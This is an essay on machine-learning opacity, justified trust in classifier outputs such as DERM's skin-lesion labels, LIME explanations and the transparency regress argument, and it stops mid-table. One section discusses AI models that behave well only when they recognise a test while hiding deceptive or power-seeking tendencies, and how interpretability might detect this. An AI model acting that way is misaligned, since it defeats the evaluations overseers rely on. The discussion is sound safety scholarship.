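# Transparency, justified trust in machine-learning outputs, and the transparency regress

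## Opacity, transparency, justification and trust

A machine-learning classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, using rules it derived from examples and that no person wrote down. Suppose a doctor photographs a mole on a patient's back, and a classifier labels the photo "melanoma", a dangerous skin cancer. The doctor can see the mole and the label, but not how the program got from one to the other. What would entitle her to believe the label?

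Many philosophers and computer scientists answer that she needs some access to how the system produced the label, which they call transparency. Durán and Jongsma argued instead, in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (*Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2021), that the label deserves belief if the system is reliable, even if nobody can follow its workings. They also argued that the demand for transparency leads to a "transparency regress", in which any process used to reveal the system's workings needs justification too, so the same demand applies to that process.

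Some doctors already have to decide whether to believe a machine-learning output. DERM, made by the company Skin Analytics, assesses skin lesions in patients whom a general practitioner has referred urgently with suspected skin cancer. NICE, the institute that advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and devices, describes the procedure in its evaluation *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). Staff photograph the lesion through a magnifying lens on a smartphone and upload the image, and a fixed algorithm returns one of seven labels, including melanoma and "benign". If the label is cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case. If it is benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway, and no specialist looks at the image unless the clinic has arranged a second reading. Whether the label can be believed therefore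 matters more when it is benign than when it is cancer or pre-cancer. NICE allowed this use for three years while more evidence is collected, and left its recommendations unchanged at its latest review, in March 2026.

### Opacity

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) gives the usual starting definition of opacity, though it was written about simulations rather than neural networks. A process is "epistemically opaque relative to a cognitive agent X at time t" exactly when X does not know, at t, "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge.) Humphreys also calls a process essentially opaque to X, a stronger notion, if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all those elements.

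Humphreys explained what makes an element relevant by using the example of a mathematical proof. One reader may regard a step as part of what justifies the theorem, while another finds it too trivial to state. Durán extends the comparison in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*. Mathematicians can survey a proof, and often do, and doing so justifies the result. Nobody can survey the computation behind the mole label, because although each step is simple arithmetic, there are far too many for a person or a team to go through while keeping track of how they combine.

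Durán and Jongsma make the point by imagining that someone halts the algorithm partway. They write that no human could account for its state at that moment, or for the states before and after. This claim needs qualifying, because an engineer can have a computer print every value in a halted network. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, accepts that one can always trace a program's path of execution, and she denies that speed is the obstacle, since one can study the record after the run. But people cannot find anything in the printout that they would recognise as a reason for the label.

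Opacity in Humphreys's sense is relative to a person and a time, so the same classifier can be opaque in more respects to the doctor than to its developer. Usage in the wider literature is looser. Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that "opacity" sometimes means a property of an AI system and sometimes the situation of the people trying to know something about it.

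The definition is also demanding, since ignorance of one relevant element is enough to make a process opaque. A person can therefore learn a great deal about a classifier that remains, strictly, opaque to her. Humphreys saw this and remarked that readers could easily define partial and full opacity for themselves. He said only that which elements are relevant depends on the kind of process, and much of the later dispute is about which ones are. If the doctor needs to know only how often the classifier errs on moles like this one, hardly any of its inner arithmetic bears on whether she may believe the label, but a lot of it does if she needs to know what in the photograph led to the label. Humphreys noted that philosophers of science have long had the same argument about instruments, over whether a user must know what happens between input and output in order to know that the display represents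 something real.

People lack such knowledge for different reasons. Jenna Burrell, in a 2016 article that Durán and Jongsma take up, separated three sources of opacity:

- **Secrecy.** A company or a state may conceal how its system works. Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, gives the example of COMPAS, a program that scores offenders' risk of reoffending for American courts and whose owner treats the calculations as trade secrets. The maker of a mole classifier could do the same.
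- **Lack of technical skill.** The doctor could have the classifier's complete code in front of her and learn nothing from it.
- **Scale and complexity.** The learned system may defeat everyone, its developers included.

Disclosure removes the opacity that comes from secrecy, and training or a knowledgeable colleague makes up for missing skill, but neither does much about scale. Walmsley traces this to a reversal in how people make programs. Humans wrote the rules in older systems, so people could in principle inspect them, whereas a machine-learning system forms its own rules from data that humans supply and keeps adjusting them. Durán and Jongsma, like Creel, concentrate on opacity from scale and complexity, which is the only kind the regress argument concerns. A regulator who forces a company to publish its code does something useful but does not reduce this kind of opacity.

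### Kinds of transparency

Creel treats transparency as the absence of opacity and divides it according to what a person knows about the system.

*Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, that is, of the high-level rules the system uses to turn an input into an output. The doctor would have it if she knew, for example, that the mole classifier combines the raggedness of the border with the number of colours and returns "melanoma" above a certain total. Developers of a neural network know the algorithm used to train it, but they typically know the resulting algorithm only as a very long list of numbers.

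*Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. For the mole classifier, this covers the network's layers, the underlying software libraries, and the way each part passes its results to the next. The code can contain mistakes even when the algorithm is right. In Creel's example, cosmologists ran the same function through two standard software packages and discovered coding errors that their field had not known about. But nobody had reason to examine the numerical details until the outputs disagreed.

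*Run transparency* is knowledge of how the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data it used. The doctor would want it if she suspected that the upload had corrupted her photograph. Creel also includes knowledge of how people gathered the data. She cites risk scores based on arrest records from a country where the chance of arrest for the same crime differs by race, which no one could discover by reading the algorithm or the code. A mole classifier would have a similar fault if its training photographs included very few dark-skinned patients.

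A person can have any of the three kinds of transparency without the others. Someone with the weights of a modest network and a photograph could trace every neuron's response and predict the label, but still not know why the network classifies moles as it does or how much each neuron contributed. Creel uses this point to argue against Humphreys, who had suggested in earlier work that a process would become transparent if people could examine it step by step. Anyone who calls the classifier transparent therefore needs to say to whom and in which respect. The doctor who asks why this mole received this label wants functional transparency, or as much of it as is relevant to her patient.

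### Ways of opening the box

A system that people cannot survey is a "black box", and the methods for dealing with one fall into three families.

Developers can avoid the black box by building an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow directly. An example is a scorecard that adds up points for a mole's width, border and colours. Durán and Jongsma report that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has proposed excluding black boxes from medicine altogether.

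They can also keep the black box and add an explainer afterwards, a separate procedure that explains how the model reached an output. Durán and Jongsma call the model A and the explainer P. In their skin-cancer example, P consists of procedures that relate the size, shape and colour of a mole to A's labels. LIME, a widely used explainer, fits a simple linear model to a classifier's predictions. If a diagnostic system returns "flu", LIME might list sneezing and headache as counting towards that output and the absence of fatigue as counting against it. Since P is a different procedure from A, its account of A can be wrong. Fidelity is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes.

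The remaining family is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to identify the features and computations inside a network that produce its outputs. With the mole classifier, they might look for a group of units that responds to ragged borders, then suppress those units and check whether the label changes.

Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, divide the methods differently, using a list of four from a survey by Guidotti and colleagues: explaining the model, explaining a single outcome, inspecting the black box, and supplying a transparent model from the start. Their main example of inspection is sensitivity analysis, in which researchers vary the inputs and record how the predictions change. Sensitivity analysis fits more naturally with the explainers, despite being called inspection, because it requires no access to the network's units.

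### Justification

A person is justified in a belief when she holds it on good grounds rather than as a guess. A justified belief can still turn out false, just as a guess can turn out true. Philosophers have long disagreed about what the grounds must be like. Internalists hold that reasons justify a belief only if the believer can access them, roughly by thinking about why she believes it. Externalists allow that facts the believer need not access can justify a belief, above all the fact that it came from a reliable source.

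Two travellers read the time from a station clock that keeps excellent time. The first checked it against her phone last week and remembers doing so. The second has never considered whether it is accurate. An externalist can count both as justified because the clock is reliable. A strict internalist will count the first as justified because she remembers the check, and will ask the second what reason he has. If the clock had stopped overnight without anyone noticing, the first traveller would still have her reason, so her belief would still be justified by internalist standards, though it would probably be false. An externalist who judges justification by reliability would say that neither traveller was justified.

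The dispute between internalists and externalists does not map directly onto the one about black boxes, because "internal" means different things in the two. Durán describes transparency as treating justification as internal to the algorithm, because it looks for grounds in the functions and values that produced the output, and reliabilist views as treating justification as external to the algorithm. This vocabulary encourages readers to align internalists with transparency and externalists with tested reliability, but Durán means inside the machine, whereas internalists mean within the believer's reach. A doctor who has read the trial results for her classifier has a reason that she can state and defend, and that reason lies wholly outside the algorithm, so she could satisfy an internalist without looking inside it. A complete account of the network's computations gives her no accessible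 reason if it sits unread on a developer's server.

Durán and Jongsma hold that a physician needs justified belief in a result before acting on it, but that this belief does not by itself justify the action. They argue that the physician must also deliberate about what is desirable for the patient. For example, a doctor may be justified in believing that a patient has melanoma and still have to ask whether the patient, who is ninety and frail, wants surgery.

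### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing trusted. People can trust someone who isn't trustworthy. Durán and Pozzi give the example of Zholia Alemi, who worked as a psychiatrist for more than twenty years without any medical qualification, and whose patients very likely trusted her. Prejudice can also lead people to disbelieve an honest and competent speaker. People can make both mistakes with classifiers, so evidence that they trust a system is not evidence that they should. The lay members of NICE's committee worried that patients whose lesion had been labelled as non-cancer by an AI system alone might not trust the decision and would go back to their general practitioner, which could happen however accurate the system was.

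Most philosophers take trust to be reliance plus something more, which Durán and Pozzi call the "extra factor". To rely on something is to expect it to keep performing as it has. People rely on a car to start, and when it fails they are disappointed, but it would be odd to feel betrayed or demand an apology. These reactions do make sense when a physician fails a patient, because patients expect her to care about their good as well as to diagnose correctly. Candidates for the extra factor include goodwill, commitment and responsibility. Some philosophers conclude that nobody can trust an algorithm, because an algorithm has none of these. Others have proposed less demanding accounts of the extra factor that an AI system, or its designers, could satisfy.

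The argument over transparency doesn't depend on settling that question, because it concerns reliance, or whether a person has adequate grounds to believe an output. When Durán and Jongsma write of trusting the results of medical AI, they mean being justified in believing them, and their argument doesn't require the software to care about the patient's interests.

Reliance of this sort comes in degrees and can differ between groups of patients. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises clinics new to DERM to consider having a clinician also read each case, and to let the system work alone once they are confident in how they have introduced it. For patients with black or brown skin, it recommends that a clinician keep reading every case throughout the three years. The results for these patients look similar so far, but they come from fewer cases.

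## The case for judging outputs by transparency

People who ask for transparency before they will believe an output may be making any of three claims:

- *Sufficiency*: if a person can see how a system produced an output, she is justified in believing it.
- *Necessity*: a person is justified in believing an output only if she can see how the system produced it.
- *Contribution*: seeing how a system produced an output can strengthen or weaken the case for believing it, alongside other evidence such as test results.

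A doctor who wants both to see the classifier's workings and to have trial results treats transparency as necessary for justified trust but not sufficient. Transparency comes in degrees, so the claim that it is necessary can be strict or mild, depending on how much a person has to see.

### Durán's definition

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) defines the view he opposes. According to his Definition 1, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output "just in case" she has been shown, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm reached it (the functions, variables and steps involved) and has reasons to believe that the algorithm really took that path. The word "indirectly" covers explainers such as LIME. Philosophers use "just in case" to mean "if and only if", so the two conditions are each necessary and together sufficient for justification.

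A case from Durán's own chapter shows that the two conditions in Definition 1 are not sufficient for justification. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people with no convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. It relied on facial traits such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth. Suppose an official learns exactly how these traits led to the label "criminal" for one man, and has good evidence that the account is accurate. She meets both conditions, so Definition 1 counts her as justified. But she has no good reason to think the man is a criminal, because nobody has shown that these traits are related to breaking the law.

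Durán concludes that the functions that compute an output cannot also justify trust in it. He allows in a note that a supporter of explainers could reply that the explainers would reveal the network's neglect of anything scientifically relevant. That reply seems right, and it counts against Definition 1 too, since seeing the workings ought to make the official reject the label.

In another note, Durán mentions a more moderate position, taken from the philosopher Carlos Zednik, and calls it contextual transparency. On this view, a person also needs to know which regularities in the world the system is tracking. The official would then have to ask whether mouth shape is associated with crime at all. This repairs the definition by bringing in evidence from outside the algorithm, so access to the algorithm is no longer sufficient. Defenders of transparency do better to argue that it is necessary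 for justified trust or contributes to it, and they have four main arguments.

### Having reasons

Someone who believes something responsibly can say why she believes it. A doctor who sees only a classifier's label, "melanoma", can't do this. If her patient asks for a reason, she can only repeat the label. If her own examination suggests a harmless mole, she can't tell whether the classifier detected something she missed or reacted to a hair lying across the skin.

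The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen makes a similar demand of scientists who use AI to classify large amounts of data. She writes that trust in a researcher has rational grounds only if someone can describe the basis of the classifications on request and explain the criteria for individual ones. Peters (2024) quotes this passage in *Living with Uncertainty* in order to dispute it. Koskinen's concern is partly with values, since sorting data involves choices that may be morally or socially unacceptable. She holds that a researcher cannot take informed responsibility for choices that nobody can describe.

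The argument shows that belief needs reasons, but trial results can supply them from outside the system. A defender of the argument can answer that trial results concern moles in general. If 95 of every 100 "melanoma" labels were correct in the trial, the doctor has the same reason to believe each of the hundred, including the five that are wrong. To tell the wrong labels from the correct ones, she needs to know something about the individual mole. This limits how she can use trial results, but it hardly makes her belief unjustified, since doctors rely on blood tests with the same limitation.

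A reason specific to this mole probably doesn't have to describe what the classifier did, either. In *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) borrow the computer scientist Tim Miller's distinction between explaining how a system made a decision and justifying the decision by saying why it is a good one. Suppose the screen points to the mole's ragged border. The doctor can see that the border is ragged, which gives her a reason to suspect melanoma even if the classifier ignored the border. That reason is medical evidence, and she could have had it without any transparency.

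### Right answers from the wrong features

Knowing what a model computes matters more when its accuracy is misleading. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) demonstrated this with a deliberately bad classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

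They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had mistaken one husky in snow for a wolf and one wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered the same questions again after seeing the photographs with explanations showing which parts of each picture had driven the prediction. Three independent evaluators decided by majority whether each student's answers had named snow or the background.

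| | Before explanations | After explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The researchers acknowledge that the sample is small. They also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look. And since the students saw only a bad classifier, the experiment cannot show whether explanations would also have lowered their trust in a good one.

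Another experiment in the same paper is better evidence that test scores can mislead. One program sorted newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and got 94.0% right on test posts from the same collection. The researchers made a second version by removing many words they judged would not help on other texts, and it scored 88.6%. On a separate set of texts about religion, the original scored 57.3% and the cleaned version 69.0%, so anyone choosing by the first test would have picked the program that did worse on the new texts. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 100 people online for each way of selecting and producing the explanations. The recruits knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. After comparing the two programs' explanations side by side, the recruits were good at choosing the one that worked better on the new texts, whichever way the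 researchers had produced the explanations.

In both experiments, the explanation acts as a defeater, which is evidence that removes a justification a person had. A student who trusted the wolf classifier because it got eight out of ten right loses that justification on learning that the classifier was responding to snow. This strongly supports the claim that transparency contributes to justified trust. It would support the claim that transparency is necessary for justified trust only if there were no other way to find the fault.

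### Contesting a decision

People affected by a decision have a different use for transparency. A woman whose bank refuses her a loan may want to know whether its system had the wrong figure for her income, because she can't dispute a mistake she doesn't know about. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC applies this point to credit, insurance, employment and housing. It argues that consumers who can't find out why a system decided against them can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions, and that the companies using the system may escape proper scrutiny.

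The EU's AI Act reflects part of this argument in two duties, both for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to make such a system transparent enough for a "deployer", the organisation that uses it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must come with instructions that cover its accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, any features that help to explain its output. Much of this is information about performance, which someone could supply without examining how the system works internally.

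Under Article 86, people significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems can obtain clear and meaningful explanations from the deployer, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, excluding critical infrastructure. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, creditworthiness, education and law enforcement among the Annex III areas. Medical devices fall under Annex I instead, so if a classifier labelled a patient's mole, the patient would ordinarily have no claim under Article 86.

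The two duties now start at different times. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed Article 13 and the other main requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to medical devices and the other products in Annex I. For the Annex I products, the European Commission may limit the duty where existing product law gives at least equal protection. The Omnibus did not change Article 86, which has therefore applied since the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026.

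In practice, the right to an explanation may have little force yet. The rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are among those postponed. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates unless their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, this exemption means a bank using an unchanged credit-scoring system that came on the market in 2026 might never owe its customers an explanation under Article 86.

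Even in their strongest form, these duties would give the doctor little help with her question. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that the draft Act treats transparency as a means to other goals, above all accountability. They distinguish a trustworthy system, which gives its user good reasons to accept an output as correct, from an accountable one, which lets people assign blame when an output turns out to be wrong. The loan applicant wants accountability. She is entitled to know why the bank turned her down whether or not the system's prediction about her was accurate, and learning why may not give her or the bank any more reason to believe the prediction. The argument from contestation is a good argument for transparency, but it is mostly about fairness and responsibility. It bears on belief only indirectly, when successful challenges reveal errors.

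They also report a warning by the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale that a right to explanation could be an illusion. Companies might keep making poor automated decisions as long as they gave explanations, even if nobody could use those explanations to overturn the decisions.

### Behaving well only when tested

Some researchers worry that advanced AI models could behave well when they recognise a test and badly the rest of the time. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a version of this worry in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wrote that training might produce models that deceive people or seek power, and that such a model would be hard to catch because it would hide the tendency. He wanted researchers to develop something like a brain scan for models, which could find such faults without relying on the model's behaviour.

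The argument can be stated with probabilities. Let G be the hypothesis that a model behaves well everywhere, and H the hypothesis that it behaves well only when it recognises a test. If it recognises every test, both hypotheses predict that it will always pass. By Bayes' theorem, after *n* passes:

P(G | *n* passes) / P(H | *n* passes) = P(G) / P(H)

However large *n* is, the odds are the same as before the testing started, so only another kind of evidence can help. This is the best argument that transparency is necessary.

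The argument depends heavily on the model recognising every test. Suppose that under H it fails to recognise one test in a hundred and misbehaves on that one. If the tests are independent, its probability of passing 500 of them is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so 500 passes would favour G by roughly 150 to 1. Assuming independence likely overstates this ratio, because a model that recognises one artificial test will probably recognise others like it. But testers can disguise their tests and watch the model in ordinary use. The argument also doesn't apply to every model. Some language models recognise tests, but nothing in a mole classifier's training rewards it for distinguishing a trial from clinical use.

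Inspecting the model's internals may not provide the missing certainty either. Neel Nanda, who led a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) shortly after Amodei's essay. He argued that neither inspection nor behavioural testing is likely to detect deception with high reliability. A search that finds no sign of deception may have missed it. Nanda still thought inspection was worth having as one of several layers of defence, which amounts to the contribution claim.

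### The double standard

We often believe people without seeing how their brains reached a conclusion. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues used this fact to argue against some proposals for explainable AI. They reviewed evidence that human decision-making has serious transparency problems of its own, and concluded that these proposals hold machines to a standard that no person meets. People justify their actions by citing beliefs, aims and considerations, and nobody asks them to describe their neurons. Zerilli and colleagues thought that explanations of algorithmic decisions should be given at the same level. They objected to the demand to see a system's inner architecture, but did not reject explanation altogether.

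Peters applies the objection to science in reply to Koskinen. He imagines a neuroradiologist who makes a preliminary diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. When asked to support it, she points to plaques in a particular region and says that she trained on thousands of scans and that all her previous classifications have been highly accurate. Most people would accept this, though irrelevant features of the scan may have influenced her without her knowledge. Peters argues that if scientists must give an accurate account of every internal process that mattered to their conclusion, no scientist can be trusted, and if they need not, it is unclear why opacity should be a special problem for AI.

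Koskinen had already denied that the two cases are on a par. She argued that an explainer offers a rationalisation after the fact and does not let researchers check whether the system's choices were morally and socially acceptable. Peters answers that explainers can sometimes make this check possible, for example by showing that a person's race or sex influenced a classification. He adds that developers can test an explanation by masking the features it highlights to see whether the model's performance drops, or by comparing the results of several explainers.

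Defenders of transparency also reply that people have long experience of how other people go wrong, whereas a classifier can fail in ways that no one would expect from a person, such as classifying an animal by the snow in the background. A fault in a widely used classifier affects patients wherever clinics use it, while a dermatologist's odd habits affect only her own patients. It may also be reasonable to ask more of machines because more is possible. Engineers can rerun a network with part of the image covered, but nobody can rerun a radiologist's past judgment that way. In *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022), Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard of transparency for certain kinds of situation, and they apply their argument to automated transport, among other cases.

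These replies justify scrutinizing machines more closely than people. But justified belief can't require a full view of the workings, or the radiologist's colleagues could never be justified in believing her. A milder requirement remains defensible, and Peters himself accepts something close to it. He rejects the demand for full transparency, but says that reliability alone is not enough for scientists to trust the developers of an opaque model. Experts must also validate the model, scientists must help design it, developers must monitor it, and its explanations must be plausible, consistent and "sufficiently faithful" to what it computes.

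### Other routes to the same ends

Maya Krishnan's objection in *Against Interpretability* (2020) also challenges the milder version. She argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it for some other purpose, such as justifying a belief or preventing discrimination. If so, they should ask directly how to achieve that purpose, since other methods may work as well or better. Interpretability is only one possible solution, and people who treat its absence as the problem overlook the others.

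The experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues fit her argument surprisingly well. They exposed the newsgroup program's weakness by running it on new texts, where its accuracy was 57.3%. They likewise described the wolf classifier's dependence on snow by reporting its answers on 60 more photographs. A person with no explainer could have found both faults by testing on data in which the useful and misleading features don't always occur together. An auditor can also check for discrimination by comparing a system's decisions across groups, without knowing how it reached them.

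Defenders of transparency reply that someone has to think of the right test first. Before seeing the explanations, fewer than half of the students mentioned snow, and even those who did also guessed at other patterns. To test each guess, they would have needed photographs that separated snow from fur colour, pose, lighting and anything else they thought of, and they would not have tested a pattern that nobody imagined. An explanation narrows the search, which is a practical and sometimes large advantage, but this does not make transparency necessary. A doctor can be justified in believing a classifier's label without an explanation if the classifier has passed well-designed trials on patients like hers.

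None of these objections refutes the claim that transparency can contribute to justified trust, since no critic denies that inspecting a model's workings can reveal a fault. The claim that transparency is necessary for justified trust is false as a general rule. It is somewhat plausible for a model that can detect when people are testing it, but even then users need evidence that the model cannot fake, and inspection is only one possible source. Transparency also contributes to justified trust only when the explanations are accurate. LIME's explanations helped the students because the classifier really was using the snow. If LIME had highlighted the animals' ears instead, the students would have had a new reason to trust a classifier that did not deserve their trust.

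## The regress argument, and whether explainers are themselves opaque

An explanation can be wrong about the model it explains, so a doctor who trusts a label because of an explanation needs a reason to think the explanation is right. Durán and Jongsma's argument against transparency starts from the question of where she could get that reason.

### The argument in five premises

Durán and Jongsma imagine a defender of transparency, S, who applies an explainer P to a black box A. S claims that at least one of P's procedures entails A's output, so that someone who knew the procedure could derive the output from it. S has a heatmap or a decision tree that P produced and believes that it represents what went on inside A, but so far nothing supports that belief. P might have sorted cases into biased groups or ignored variables that matter. Durán and Jongsma conclude that S is justified in believing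 that A is now transparent only if P is transparent too, and the same question arises about P as about A.

They give the argument in a few paragraphs of continuous prose. Written out with its assumptions, it has five premises:

1. S trusts A's output because of what P shows about how A produced it.
2. S's belief that P matches A needs a justification of its own.
3. Only the transparency of P could supply that justification.
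4. P is as opaque as A.
5. A demand for justification that repeats in this way leaves S unjustified.

It follows that S is not justified in trusting A's output.

Suppose a doctor believes a classifier's label "melanoma" because an explainer's heatmap colours the mole's ragged border red. She needs a reason to think that the classifier responded to the border. If she can get that reason only by seeing how the explainer made the heatmap, and the explainer is as hard to follow as the classifier, she is no better off than before. Applying a second explainer to the first would put her in the same position again.

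Premises 3 and 5 are about justification in general, which philosophers debated long before neural networks existed. Premises 1, 2 and 4 are about explainers and their users, so evidence about real explainers can support or undermine those premises.

The original wording leaves it unclear whether premise 4 is about S's knowledge or about P itself. Durán and Jongsma first write that "for all S knows, P is as opaque as A", which would be true for anyone who hadn't looked into P, even if P were a simple sum. In the next paragraph they write that P is "strictly speaking, still opaque". The regress requires P itself to be opaque, because if S merely didn't know how P worked, S could read its documentation. *Transparent AI*, a commentary on the article, says more cautiously that explainers "cannot fully overcome the opacity" of black-box models. This claim is easier to defend but too weak to produce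 a regress, because S could still learn a great deal from an explainer that removed nine tenths of a model's opacity.

Durán and Jongsma also leave unclear how strong a conclusion they want. They write that transparency does not offer sufficient reasons for trust and at best contributes to it. But they also write that P at no point offers genuine reasons to believe that S has interpreted A, which would mean that P contributes nothing. The five premises lead to this stronger conclusion, since an explanation that S has no reason to believe adds nothing to her case for trusting the output.

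The passage that sets out the argument does not name it, but later that year, replying to critics in *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) called it the "algorithm regress" and counted avoiding it among the advantages of their own view. The phrase "transparency regress" seems to have first appeared in print in the 2025 survey by Durán and Pozzi, who use it as an alternative to "algorithmic regress". They label the successive explainers IP₁, IP₂ and so on, for "interpretable predictor". They also add manipulation to the reasons for suspecting an explainer, since the company behind COMPAS, or a bank, could offer a kind of transparency that suits its own interests.

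### The charge of circularity

In his 2026 chapter, Durán makes a different objection, arguing that people reason in a circle if they justify a network's output by citing the functions that computed it.

Durán's lecture slides, *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science*, connect the two objections. They draw the regress as a column of explainers, each added to answer a question about the one before. Durán then considers stopping the regress at the start with what he calls "Level-0 transparency", meaning either that the explainer is itself transparent, with LIME and a similar method called SHAP as his examples, or that A is transparent and needs no explainer. He next objects that transparency is "self-justification", because the algorithm generates both the output and the evidence for it. According to the slides, the regress leads to paralysis, since S can never establish any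 belief, while self-justification leads to isolation, since no outside criticism can reach the system. Another set of his slides, *Hacia una epistemología de algoritmos*, reproduces the abstract of a paper that pairs the regress with "bootstrapping", which is apparently another name for the same charge of circularity.

Together, the objections would leave a defender of transparency with no acceptable source of evidence. Relying on a separate explainer would lead to a regress, and relying on the model itself would be circular.

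The charge of circularity is the weaker of the two. An argument is circular when it assumes what it is supposed to establish. Checking a long multiplication by reading through the working isn't circular, even though the working produced the answer, because the checker compares each line with rules of arithmetic that she knows independently. Likewise, a doctor who learns that a classifier responded to a ragged border can compare this with what she knows about melanoma. Her reasoning would be circular only if her sole reason for thinking that borders matter was that the classifier uses them.

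Durán's examples do not establish a circle either. In the chapter, he uses the face classifier, whose developers defended it by citing its accuracy. But they measured accuracy by comparing its labels with a record of who had been convicted or was wanted, which is evidence from outside the network. In the slides, he uses a picture from an article by Rudin, in which one heatmap explains why a network might label a photograph "Siberian husky" and another, almost identical, explains why it might label the same photograph "transverse flute". Durán concludes that the evidence for "husky" has no priority over the evidence for "flute". He is right about these heatmaps, because they do not discriminate between the labels, but a method whose heatmaps differed for the two labels might well give someone a reason to prefer one.

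### Trust that rests on an explainer

Some people's trust in an output does depend on an explainer, as Premise 1 describes. Durán and Pozzi discuss a model that classifies a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, although he has $14,000 in capital gains. The classification is surprising because only 2.1% of people in the data with gains above $10,000 have low incomes. The explainer QII, which measures how much each input influences the output, attributes the result mainly to his marital status, relationship and education, and not to his country of origin. Durán and Pozzi present this report as justifying the belief that the result has scientific value. Someone who suspected the model of prejudice and now accepts its answer accepts it because of P. If QII had understated the influence of the man's country of origin, that person would have given up a correct suspicion.

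Many users have grounds other than an explainer for trusting an output. If a doctor with a heatmap and good trial results stops believing the heatmap, she loses only the support it added and can still rely on the trial results. The regress argument therefore threatens trust that rests solely or mainly on an explainer. This includes the trust of anyone who accepts Durán's Definition 1 and relies on an explainer to learn the path to the output.

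An explanation can also be useful to someone who doesn't yet believe it. They can treat it as a hint and check it, as the students could have done with the snow, without first having a justification for it, just as a detective can follow up an anonymous letter.

### Working through LIME by hand

LIME is simple enough to show exactly how an explainer can fail to match a model. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues define LIME's explanation of a case *x* as the simple model *g* that makes this total as small as possible:

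explanation(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of [ L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*) ]

Here *f* is the black box and *G* is a family of simple models, such as linear ones. LIME creates varied versions of *x* by switching features on and off, and asks *f* for its output on each. L measures how badly *g* reproduces those outputs, usually as a weighted sum of squared errors:

L = Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

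The weight π(*z*) is larger when the varied case *z* closely resembles *x*. Ω(*g*) penalizes complexity, which keeps the explanation short.

Suppose a black box diagnoses flu from two symptoms. Let *x*₁ be 1 if the patient is sneezing and 0 if not, and define *x*₂ the same way for headache. The black box computes the score *f* = *x*₁ · *x*₂, which is 1 if both symptoms are present and 0 otherwise. The patient has both, and the doctor uses LIME to explain the score of 1.

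There are only four possible patients. The actual patient gets weight 1, and LIME multiplies the weight by *w* for each symptom changed. Patients with one symptom therefore get weight *w*, and the patient with neither gets *w*². The analyst chooses *w*, usually indirectly, by setting how fast the weights fall with distance. A linear model *g* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ is already short, so the penalty can be ignored. LIME then has to minimise:

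(1 − *b*₀ − *b*₁ − *b*₂)² + *w*(*b*₀ + *b*₁)² + *w*(*b*₀ + *b*₂)² + *w*²*b*₀²

The two symptoms play the same role, so *b*₁ and *b*₂ are equal, and we can call them both *b*. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations:

1 − *b*₀ − 2*b* = *w*(*b*₀ + *b*)

1 − *b*₀ − 2*b* = 2*w*(*b*₀ + *b*) + *w*²*b*₀

Subtracting one from the other gives *b* = −(1 + *w*)*b*₀, and putting that back into the first equation gives:

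*b* = 1/(1 + *w*) and *b*₀ = −1/(1 + *w*)²

If the analyst weights all four patients equally (*w* = 1), LIME assigns sneezing and headache a contribution of 0.5 each. If she sets *w* to 0.25, it assigns each 0.8. The black box and the patient are the same in both cases, so the analyst's setting alone changed the explanation.

| Patient | Black box | LIME's model, *w* = 1 | LIME's model, *w* = 0.25 |
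| --- | --- | --- | --- |
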